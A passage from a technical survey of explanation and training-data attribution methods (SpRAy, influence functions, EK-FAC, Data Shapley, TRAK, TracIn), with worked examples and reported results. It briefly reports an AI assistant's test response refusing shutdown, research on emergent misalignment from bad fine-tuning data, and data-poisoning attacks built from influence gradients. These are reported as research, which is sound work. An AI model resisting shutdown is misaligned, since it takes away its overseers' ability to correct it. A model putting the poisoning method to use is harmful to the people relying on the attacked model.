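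Suppose four reviews have these words in their explanations, each with a score of 1: "boring" and "plot"; "boring", "slow" and "acting"; "boring" and "slow"; "music" and "sound". SP-LIME picks the second review first. It then picks the fourth, which adds two new words, while the first would add only "plot" and the third would add none. In simulations where a user had to choose the better of two classifiers, SP-LIME's picks worked much better than random examples when the user saw only a few. But SP-LIME counts a word as covered after one appearance. If "not" counts against "positive" in one chosen review and for it in another, the second use adds no coverage.

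### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

For images, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, group whole explanations by similarity. Their method, SpRAy, works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, and shrink the heatmaps to the same size.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
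3. Apply spectral clustering, which groups heatmaps linked by chains of close neighbours.
4. Look for classes whose heatmaps form clearly separate clusters, and have a person inspect them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy, and found four clusters. In one, the classifier focused on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, it focused on a copyright tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits confirm the shortcut without relying on the heatmaps.

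Individual heatmaps had already exposed the tag, so the horse example mainly shows that SpRAy can find a known problem automatically. SpRAy also found that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the pictures, which people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that a few good heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy on brain scans to study a shortcut that arises when software removes the skull from the images.

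### Pooling scores for text

Token positions don't correspond across texts, so feature-score summaries for a text dataset usually group scores by word. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the scores of those tokens are first added up for each occurrence, and then the scores of all the word's occurrences are pooled.

The pooling rule affects which words rank highest. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) compares rules for Anchors, a method that picks a few words that are enough to keep a prediction unchanged. One rule takes the square root of the number of times a word is picked, and another divides the number of picks by the number of occurrences. If Anchors picks "excellent" in 150 of its 200 occurrences and "the" in 150 of 10,000, the first rule gives both words 12.2, while the second gives them 0.75 and 0.015. The second rule is better here, but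 it would give the maximum score of 1 to a name that occurs once and happens to be picked.

Neither rule separates a word's different uses. "Not" supports "positive" in "not bad" and opposes it in "not good", so its average score may be close to zero. Plotting the distribution of its scores would reveal the two uses, and pooling scores by two-word phrase would separate them.

### How far vision-language models rely on the question

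Scores can also be pooled by the role of the tokens. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, did this for models that answer questions about images. Asked the colour of a green banana, such a model may say "yellow" because bananas usually are. To measure this tendency, they compute Shapley values for the value function

v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_none) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

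where KL measures how far apart two distributions over the possible answers are. The model gives p_text when it sees the text without the image, p_none when all the scored tokens are hidden, and p_S when it sees only the tokens in S. A token scores above zero if it pulls the model towards its text-only answer. With φ_T as the mean score of the question's tokens and φ_V as the mean score of the image regions, the language prior bias of one answer is

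LPB = φ_T − [ ln(1 + e^(−φ_V)) − ln 2 ]

It falls when the image pulls the model away from the text-only answer. No correct answer is needed to compute it.

The main test collected 7,578 answers from nine models about pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB to 15% in the tenth with the highest, and the rank correlation between LPB and correctness was −0.568. This is partly due to the test's design, since the text-only answer tends to be wrong and staying close to it tends to produce an error. LPB was much worse at identifying one model's errors on two sets of more ordinary questions, where the chance that a wrong answer had a higher LPB than a right one was 0.63 and 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

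Mean LPB can't be used to rank the models, because the scale of the value function depends on each model's own text-only answers. Molmo2-8B was the most accurate, at 71.0%, with a mean LPB of −0.069, while Qwen3-VL-8B was 55.3% accurate, with a much lower mean of −0.355. A high score isn't always a fault, because a model should answer some questions from the text, such as what colour people associate with stop signs.

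Scoring thousands of answers this way would be slow with KernelSHAP, which took 23 seconds per answer with 1,500 samples. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network to predict the scores in 0.13 seconds, and the resulting LPB values correlated with KernelSHAP's at about 0.99. They also added LPB to the training loss of eight models. This raised accuracy on the pictures that contradict common sense by an average of 4.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, with gains for seven of the eight models. Moving away from the text-only answer improves accuracy on that test, so the gain may not carry over to questions where the text-only answer is usually right.

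## Tracing a prediction to training examples with influence functions

Scores for input features can show that a model relies on a copyright tag or the colour of a box, but not which training examples caused this. Leave-one-out retraining could, but it requires a new training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out result without retraining. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

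### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z for a model with parameters θ. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the new parameters minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which removes it.
2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R + ε ∇L(z) = 0.
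3. Let Δ be the small move from θ̂ to the new minimum. ∇R is zero at θ̂ and becomes about HΔ after the move, where H is the Hessian of R. This gives HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, if we ignore the fact that ∇L(z) also changes slightly.
4. Solve for the move: Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Multiply by the gradient of the test loss to get the change in that loss.

With ε = −1/n, the estimated change in test loss after removing z is

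(1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The test gradient, on the left, measures how much each parameter affects the prediction we want to explain. The training gradient, on the right, measures how strongly the example would change the parameters in a training step. This gradient is near zero for an example that the model already fits well, so influence functions rank confidently predicted examples as unimportant, which Deng and colleagues cite as a known bias.

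The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the loss on the other examples rises when a parameter moves. If the average loss has a curvature of 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along another, a training example with the same gradient along both moves the second parameter 100 times as far, because moving it raises the loss on the rest of the data much less. Koh and Liang demonstrated the effect of this term with a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative, even though many of those images made the prediction worse.

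The sign of an influence score depends on the convention. In the formula above, a positive score means that removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helpful. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect on the test loss of adding weight to an example, so helpful examples have negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses their sign, so a positive score again means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence.

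### The mean of four numbers

For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, and predict θ for every input. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on each example z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence function therefore estimates that removing 10 shifts the prediction by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

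The estimate differs from the true shift because step 3 ignores the change in curvature. Removing 10 also removes its quarter of the curvature, which falls from 1 to ¾, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the true shift of −2. The exact prediction with extra weight ε on 10 is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and the influence function follows the tangent to this curve at ε = 0. For the mean of n numbers, the true shift is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 numbers the difference is only 0.1%.

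Now suppose the test value is 1. The test loss is ½(4 − 1)² = 4.5 and its gradient is 3.

| Number removed | Estimated shift | True shift | Estimated change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −4.5 | −4 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order. For 10, the estimated shift is too small, but the estimated fall in the loss is too large. This is because the formula also treats the loss as a straight line, while the actual loss flattens out as the prediction approaches 1.

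### Image classifiers, spam and hospital patients

The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Koh and Liang checked the estimates against retraining. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for the 500 most influential images. For a small neural network that violated both assumptions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images.

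They then compared two image classifiers that recognised the same clownfish using different evidence. Both were trained on 900 photos of dogs and 900 of fish. One was a support vector machine, an older method that compared images by their pixels. Training images had less influence on this model's prediction the more their pixels differed from the test photo's. Among the images close to the test photo, fish mostly helped and dogs mostly hurt. The other classifier used Inception, a pretrained neural network. Its most helpful images showed the clownfish's distinctive markings, and some photos of dogs also helped it classify the fish.

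Influence functions can also be used to attack a model. The derivative of the influence with respect to a training image's pixels shows how to alter the image to do the most damage. One experiment separately attacked each of 591 test photos that Inception had classified correctly. Invisibly changing one training image and retraining made the model misclassify the targeted photo in 335 cases. Changing ten training images per attack worked for all but one photo.

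In the experiment on mislabelled email, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 messages and simulated a person checking them. They ranked each message by its influence on its own loss, which can be computed without test data. Checking in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking the messages with the highest loss first, and much faster than checking at random.

The hospital model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted, based on 127 features of 20,000 patients. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten in the data had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem wasn't obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking children. But when Koh and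 Liang computed influences for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three readmitted children pushed the prediction toward the wrong answer, while the fourth pushed it toward the right one.

These demonstrations are convincing, but most of them use models that suit the theory. The spam and hospital models were logistic regressions, and Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of Inception, which also amounts to logistic regression. The only neural network they trained in full had about 2,600 parameters.

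### Failures in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used larger networks to repeat the comparison with retraining. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and actual effects of the 40 most influential images of handwritten digits on the test image with the highest loss. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters, which makes the loss more bowl-shaped.

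| Network, from smallest to deepest | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Errors in inverting the Hessian explain little of this. On a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, Basu and colleagues computed the Hessian exactly, and the correlation still fell from 0.97 with weight decay to 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, three of the five networks did better without weight decay, and the results depended heavily on the test image.

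On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. These low correlations reflect problems with retraining as much as with influence functions. Basu and colleagues measured the "true" effect of an image by training the finished model for two more passes over the data without it. When they trained for two more passes with all the images, the loss on one of the two test images still changed by 0.679. The effect of removing a single image is unlikely to stand out against changes that large.

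### What the estimate measures instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- Starting point: retraining starts from random parameters, but the estimate describes small moves from the trained ones.
- Proximity: a term that makes the Hessian invertible also holds the parameters near their current values.
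- Unfinished training: retraining also continues the training that the original run stopped short of completing.
- Linearisation: the estimate follows a tangent, as in the four-number example.
- Solver error: software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every kind of neural network they tested. These aren't errors in the calculation, since they come from comparing the estimate with the answer to a different question. Bae and colleagues defined the question that influence functions do answer, and called the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the parameters at the end of training, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

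(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The PBRF describes a model that has been pushed to unlearn one example, z, while changing as little else as possible. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, measured by a Bregman divergence D. For the loss ½(θ − z)², D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The second term rewards a worse fit to z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values.

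In the four-number example, suppose training stopped early, with the prediction at 5 instead of 4. Continuing without the 10 would bring it to 2, a change of −3, but continuing with all four numbers would lower it by 1 anyway. With λ = 0, the PBRF gives a change of −1.67, which reflects only the removal of the 10. The influence function estimates −1.25, and its gap from −1.67 is the same linearisation error as before.

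Bae and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and removed 20 random examples from the training data, one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the true effect.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
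| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples, each correlation is imprecise, but the last column is higher in every row. Researchers have largely accepted this account. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) estimates the influence of groups of examples and checks its results against the PBRF instead of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classic answer to the original formula's poor performance.

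Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which was the main reason for using influence functions. But it doesn't provide the effect of retraining, which is needed to tell whether a model would have learned a skill at all without certain documents.

### Approximating the Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian H with p² entries, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using LiSSA, which estimates H⁻¹ times the test gradient by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. LiSSA extends to matrices a simple series for inverting a number. For example, if the curvature is 0.5, its inverse is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The estimate can be reused for every training example, but each new test input needs a new series, often with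 thousands of steps.

The Hessian of a neural network can also have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes the inverse undefined or misleading. Most recent work therefore replaces it with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and never has negative curvature. Adding a damping term λ to the curvature in every direction guarantees an inverse. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse would multiply the training gradient's component by 1,000 without damping, but by only about 10 with λ = 0.1. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped matrix gives the exact first-order influence for the PBRF, so it is more than a substitute for the Hessian. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that too small a λ makes the estimates much less accurate, and there is no obvious way to tune it without knowing the true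 effects.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to reach models with 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work had 300 million. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so each has its own block of the matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has 10¹² entries. The method compresses the block as follows:

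1. Write the gradient of each weight as an input value times the gradient of an output. Assume that these two vary independently over the data.
2. Record how the 1,000 inputs vary together in one matrix, and how the 1,000 output gradients vary together in another. This takes two million numbers, and combining the two matrices gives a million directions in the space of weights.
3. Measure the actual curvature along each of the million directions, which corrects some of the error from step 1.
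4. To apply the inverse, divide by the curvature plus λ along each direction.

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation but is done only once per model. Grosse and colleagues compared it with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster for several test inputs. Both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients, the simplification that TracIn uses.

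For simplicity, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and ignored the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this simplification on a model with about 1.6 million parameters and found that leaving out attention lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523.

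### Searching the training data

Once the Hessian is approximated, the bottleneck is computing the training gradients. Doing this for every document in a corpus takes about as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried searching only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the test input, but this misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. As an alternative, they compressed the gradients of many test inputs so that they fit in memory together, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all of them.

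Another approach is to store a compressed gradient for each training example. Multiplying a gradient by a suitable random matrix gives a much shorter list of numbers, and the dot products between these short lists approximate those between the full gradients. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately and so never builds the full gradient. With 32 numbers kept for each, LoGra stores 1,024 numbers for the 1,000-by-1,000 layer instead of a million. It was about as accurate as slower methods in tests that removed data, and it works on models with billions of parameters. It is meant for working out how much to pay the people who supply training data.

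TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts, also builds an index of projected gradients. It estimates the curvature in one pass over the data and corrects the gradients for it. It then scales each gradient to length 1, so that a passage can't rank highly for every question just because its gradient is large. The index covered the model's whole training corpus, so Chang and colleagues could score every passage exactly, without a keyword filter.

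### Influence and model size

Grosse and colleagues computed influences for four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, searching at least 10 million passages for most test inputs. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the model's answer by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages had between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Influence was therefore concentrated, but no answer came from just a handful of passages, except for famous quotations, where the most influential passages contained the quotation itself.

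The most consistent finding was that influential passages became more abstract as models grew. In one test input, an AI assistant refused to be shut down, saying that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with this response but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. For an arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's top passages included a legal text about elevator clips, while the largest model's were about solving mathematical problems. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of two test inputs, but their influence grew with model size.

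Even the largest model was sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote training sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that named the office before the man strongly influenced the model's completion of the fact. Sentences that named the man first had little influence, and deleting the office from them did not change that influence, so they seemed to contribute only the name. In one English-to-Mandarin translation example, reversing the order of the languages in a training passage reduced its influence from 0.116 to 0.030, little more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

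These estimates describe small changes to a model that has already been trained. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still learn to reverse a fact over a long training run. They also studied the models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their results therefore suggest where a response such as refusing a shutdown could have come from, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

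### Facts and reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models look up the answers to mathematical problems or work them out. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple problems each, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They then ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each answer.

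| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning problems with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope problems with a method of solution in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's figure for facts is probably lower because its questions were more obscure, such as the year a particular library opened. For reasoning, documents that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern. Many of the documents that influenced the slope problems contained a formula or code for computing the slope, and the programming site StackExchange appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as expected from its share of the data.

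Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply general procedures when they reason. The models might instead retrieve answers from documents so rare that a sample of 5 million missed them. To check this, the researchers searched part of the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found documents that contained answers to individual steps but weren't among the 500 most influential. Problems that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the correlations. These results make retrieval unlikely for sums with small numbers, but they are weaker evidence about harder mathematics or the far more capable models of 2026.

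They also tested the rankings by removing the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and training it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than after removing random documents or those with the most similar gradients. This is useful evidence because influence functions estimate changes in loss, not in accuracy.

### Influence over many training runs

Training the same network twice on the same data gives different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proposes measuring how an example changes the distribution of outcomes over training runs. This change could be measured by the difference in mean or variance with and without the example, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes have to move to turn one distribution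 into the other.

Suppose a model gives a test input a score of 0.5 in every run that includes a certain training example, but without that example gives 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. Removing the example leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance from 0 to 0.25, and the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions is 0.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when fitting a curve to artificial data. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. They also identified images of handwritten digits that mainly affected the variance, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

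Mlodozeniec and colleagues give another reason why influence functions can work on deep networks. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the loss is not convex. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through every training step. Each step shrinks the accumulated effect in proportion to the curvature, then adds the contribution of the example's gradient at that step. In the four-number model, with a step size of 0.5 and a prediction that starts at 4, the estimated effect of removing 10 goes from 0 to −0.75, −1.125 and −1.3125, and settles at −1.5, which is also the influence function's estimate. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments, but it takes more computation.

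### Explaining a trait instead of a test loss

The test loss is a poor target for finding out what made a model flattering or malicious. A flattering answer can take many forms, and influence computed from the loss on one answer gives high scores to training examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. This strength is v · a(x), where v is a direction in one layer's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil", and a(x) is the model's activation at that layer on an input x. The gradient of v · a(x) replaces the test gradient, and the rest of the formula stays the same. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) earlier traced concepts in image classifiers to training data using TRAK, a related method.

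Kowal and colleagues also derive cheaper scores by simplifying the formula. Ignoring the curvature and the link between parameters and activations leaves roughly

v · [ a(training answer) − a(model's own answer) ]

which asks whether the training example would move the model towards the trait. Dropping the second activation is faster still, because the model no longer has to write its own answer. But that version can give a high score to an example that resembles what the model already does, and which would therefore teach it little.

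| Score | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | 1,170 |
| Difference from the model's own answer | 142 |
| Activation on the training answer alone | 57 |

They tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Each of four datasets was half harmless and half bad. They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned the model again and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. For Qwen2.5-7B, concept influence worked best on all four datasets, and the faster scores often matched ordinary influence functions. It may therefore be practical to filter a large dataset with the fastest score and use the slower ones only on the examples it flags.

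All of these scores depend on the direction v. If v also responds to rude language, for example, the method will wrongly attribute the behaviour to rude but harmless examples, and a more accurate Hessian won't correct that. *Steering by Influence* applies the idea in reverse, using influence scores to weight the examples from which it builds a direction for steering a model's behaviour. The curvature term helps it favour examples that affect the intended concept over those that disturb the model broadly.

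## Scoring training examples by retraining, checkpoints and surrogate models

Influence functions start from a trained model and estimate the effect of a small change to its training data. Researchers can also measure these effects by training more models, which may take hundreds of thousands of runs, or estimate them from a record of how one model changed during training.

### Leave-one-out retraining

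Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct way to score an example, but its results are noisy, because even two runs on the same data differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits the output of a run into two parts:

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

Here S is the training data, ξ stands for the run's random choices, F(S) is the average output over many runs, and ε is noise that averages to zero. Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one example changes it by 0.001. Measuring that change with a standard error half its size takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

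Removing one training example has a real effect, though it is hard to detect. For a small network trained on a dataset about concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects approached 0.9 once they averaged over hundreds of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) made similar measurements for GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained on 1,024 passages. Removing 50 of the passages, one at a time, and repeating everything with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs. Scoring all 1,024 passages this way would take 51,250 runs.

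### Duplicates and Data Shapley

Even without noise, leave-one-out fails on duplicate training examples, as it does on repeated sentences in a prompt. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly if its training data include at least one copy of a certain picture. If there are two copies, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Data Shapley avoids this by averaging each example's contribution over subsets of the training data. It treats the examples as players and the accuracy of a model trained on a subset as that subset's payoff. Data Banzhaf also averages over subsets, but gives them all the same weight.

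| Copies in the training data | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) estimated Shapley values by adding examples in random orders and training a new model after each addition. They stopped each order once the accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, because later examples add little. For a dataset of 1,000 patients, one order takes 1,000 training runs, or about 100 if the accuracy levels off after the first 100 patients.

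They used the values to find wrong labels in three datasets. Checking the lowest-valued examples first found the errors with fewer checks than leave-one-out did. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but for the other two models it did about as well as checking at random.

Data Shapley could also help set prices for data. Ghorbani and Zou used it to value the patient records that 22 British health centres had contributed to models for predicting cancer. For colon cancer, the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the others. These records may still have been accurate, because a low value shows only that a supplier's data didn't help a particular model on a particular test set.

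Researchers can also use these values to decide which data to collect. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's medical data, then used it to choose from 2,000 candidate patients. Adding the patients with the highest predicted values improved accuracy faster than adding patients at random. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), Data Shapley is becoming a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

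Sellers can manipulate payments based on Shapley values. If two sellers each hold one copy of the picture, each earns 1/2. If one of them secretly adds a second copy, each of the three copies is worth 1/3, and that seller's share rises to 2/3. With Banzhaf values, the share would stay at 1/2, since each copy would be worth 1/4.

### Data Banzhaf and random training

Randomness in training affects Shapley values too. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, scored CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in random seed. For a sample of 20 images, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values. Five of the 20 images had wrong labels, but their scores largely overlapped with those of the other 15.

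The weights explain part of this. With 20 examples, the Shapley value gives 1/20 of the total weight to the single subset that contains all 19 others, and another 1/20 is split among the 92,378 subsets of nine. An unlucky training run on that one subset of 19 can therefore change the score a lot. The Banzhaf value spreads the weight evenly over all 524,288 subsets, so no single run affects the score much.

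Wang and Jia compared the methods by their "safety margin", the smallest change to the models' accuracies that could swap the ranks of two clearly different examples. They proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any score that satisfies Shapley's axioms apart from efficiency, the requirement that the scores sum to the total. They consider efficiency unnecessary because many uses need only a ranking. A buyer with a fixed budget would have to rescale the scores, because three copies of the picture have a combined Banzhaf value of only 3/4.

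The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. We can train models on random subsets of the data, including each example with probability one half. An example's score is then the average accuracy of the models trained on it minus the average accuracy of the others. Every model contributes to every example's score, so we don't need separate runs for each example.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022 to predict the output of a model from the list of examples in its training data. They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded their outputs on each test image. For each test image, they then fitted a linear surrogate:

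g(S) = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The weight wᵢ is the score of training image i, and b is a constant. The fit uses LASSO because most of the 50,000 training images hardly affect any one test image. ContextCite later used LASSO for sentences in a prompt.

Datamodels are closely related to the Banzhaf value. If each example is included independently with probability one half, then with enough models and no penalty, each weight equals the average output with the example minus the average output without it. Datamodels therefore also split the credit between duplicates. Ilyas and colleagues used large weights to find test images with near-copies in the training data. Such copies can make a classifier's accuracy look better than it is.

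The 300,000 models can be reused for any number of test images, but training so many is feasible only for small networks.

### TRAK

TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for similar scores from only a handful of trained models:

1. Train several models, usually on random subsets of the data.
2. For each training example and test input, compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to its parameters. Multiply it by a random matrix to shorten it to a few thousand numbers.
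3. Treat the network as a logistic regression that takes these short lists as its inputs.
4. Apply the known formula for removing an example from a logistic regression, and average the scores over the models.

For one model, the score of training example i is roughly

φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ is the table of all the training examples' shortened gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label. The last factor is near zero for an example the model classifies confidently, so TRAK shares this bias with influence functions.

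Researchers have used TRAK to trace generated images to training images. A diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, doesn't give a convenient probability for the finished image, so the user has to choose another number to explain. The survey by Deng and colleagues lists several options, including the training loss and a measure of the size of the model's noise prediction. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that quantities with no theoretical justification predicted the effects of removing training images much better than the loss did. Users therefore can't rely on theory alone to choose the number.

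### TracIn and Data Shapley in one run

TracIn, from 2020, needs no extra training. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. At each checkpoint θₜ, it multiplies the gradients of the training example z and the test input, then adds up the products:

TracIn(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

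*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025) derives nearly the same sum from Shapley values. It treats each training step as a game whose players are the examples used in that step and whose payoff is the resulting fall in validation loss. If the loss were linear over such a short step, the payoff would be a sum of gradient products, one per example, and each example's Shapley value would be its own product. Adding an example's values over all steps gives its score for that training run, without training on any subsets.

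The shortcut loses some of the appeal of Shapley values because its linear approximation leaves out interactions between examples. If two copies of an example are used in the same step, each gets the score it would have had alone. A second version includes curvature to capture interactions between pairs of examples.

### SOURCE and MAGIC

TracIn measures an example's effect at each training step, but later steps can undo that effect. Unrolled differentiation accounts for later steps, but it requires the parameters at every step, which are impractical to store for a large model.

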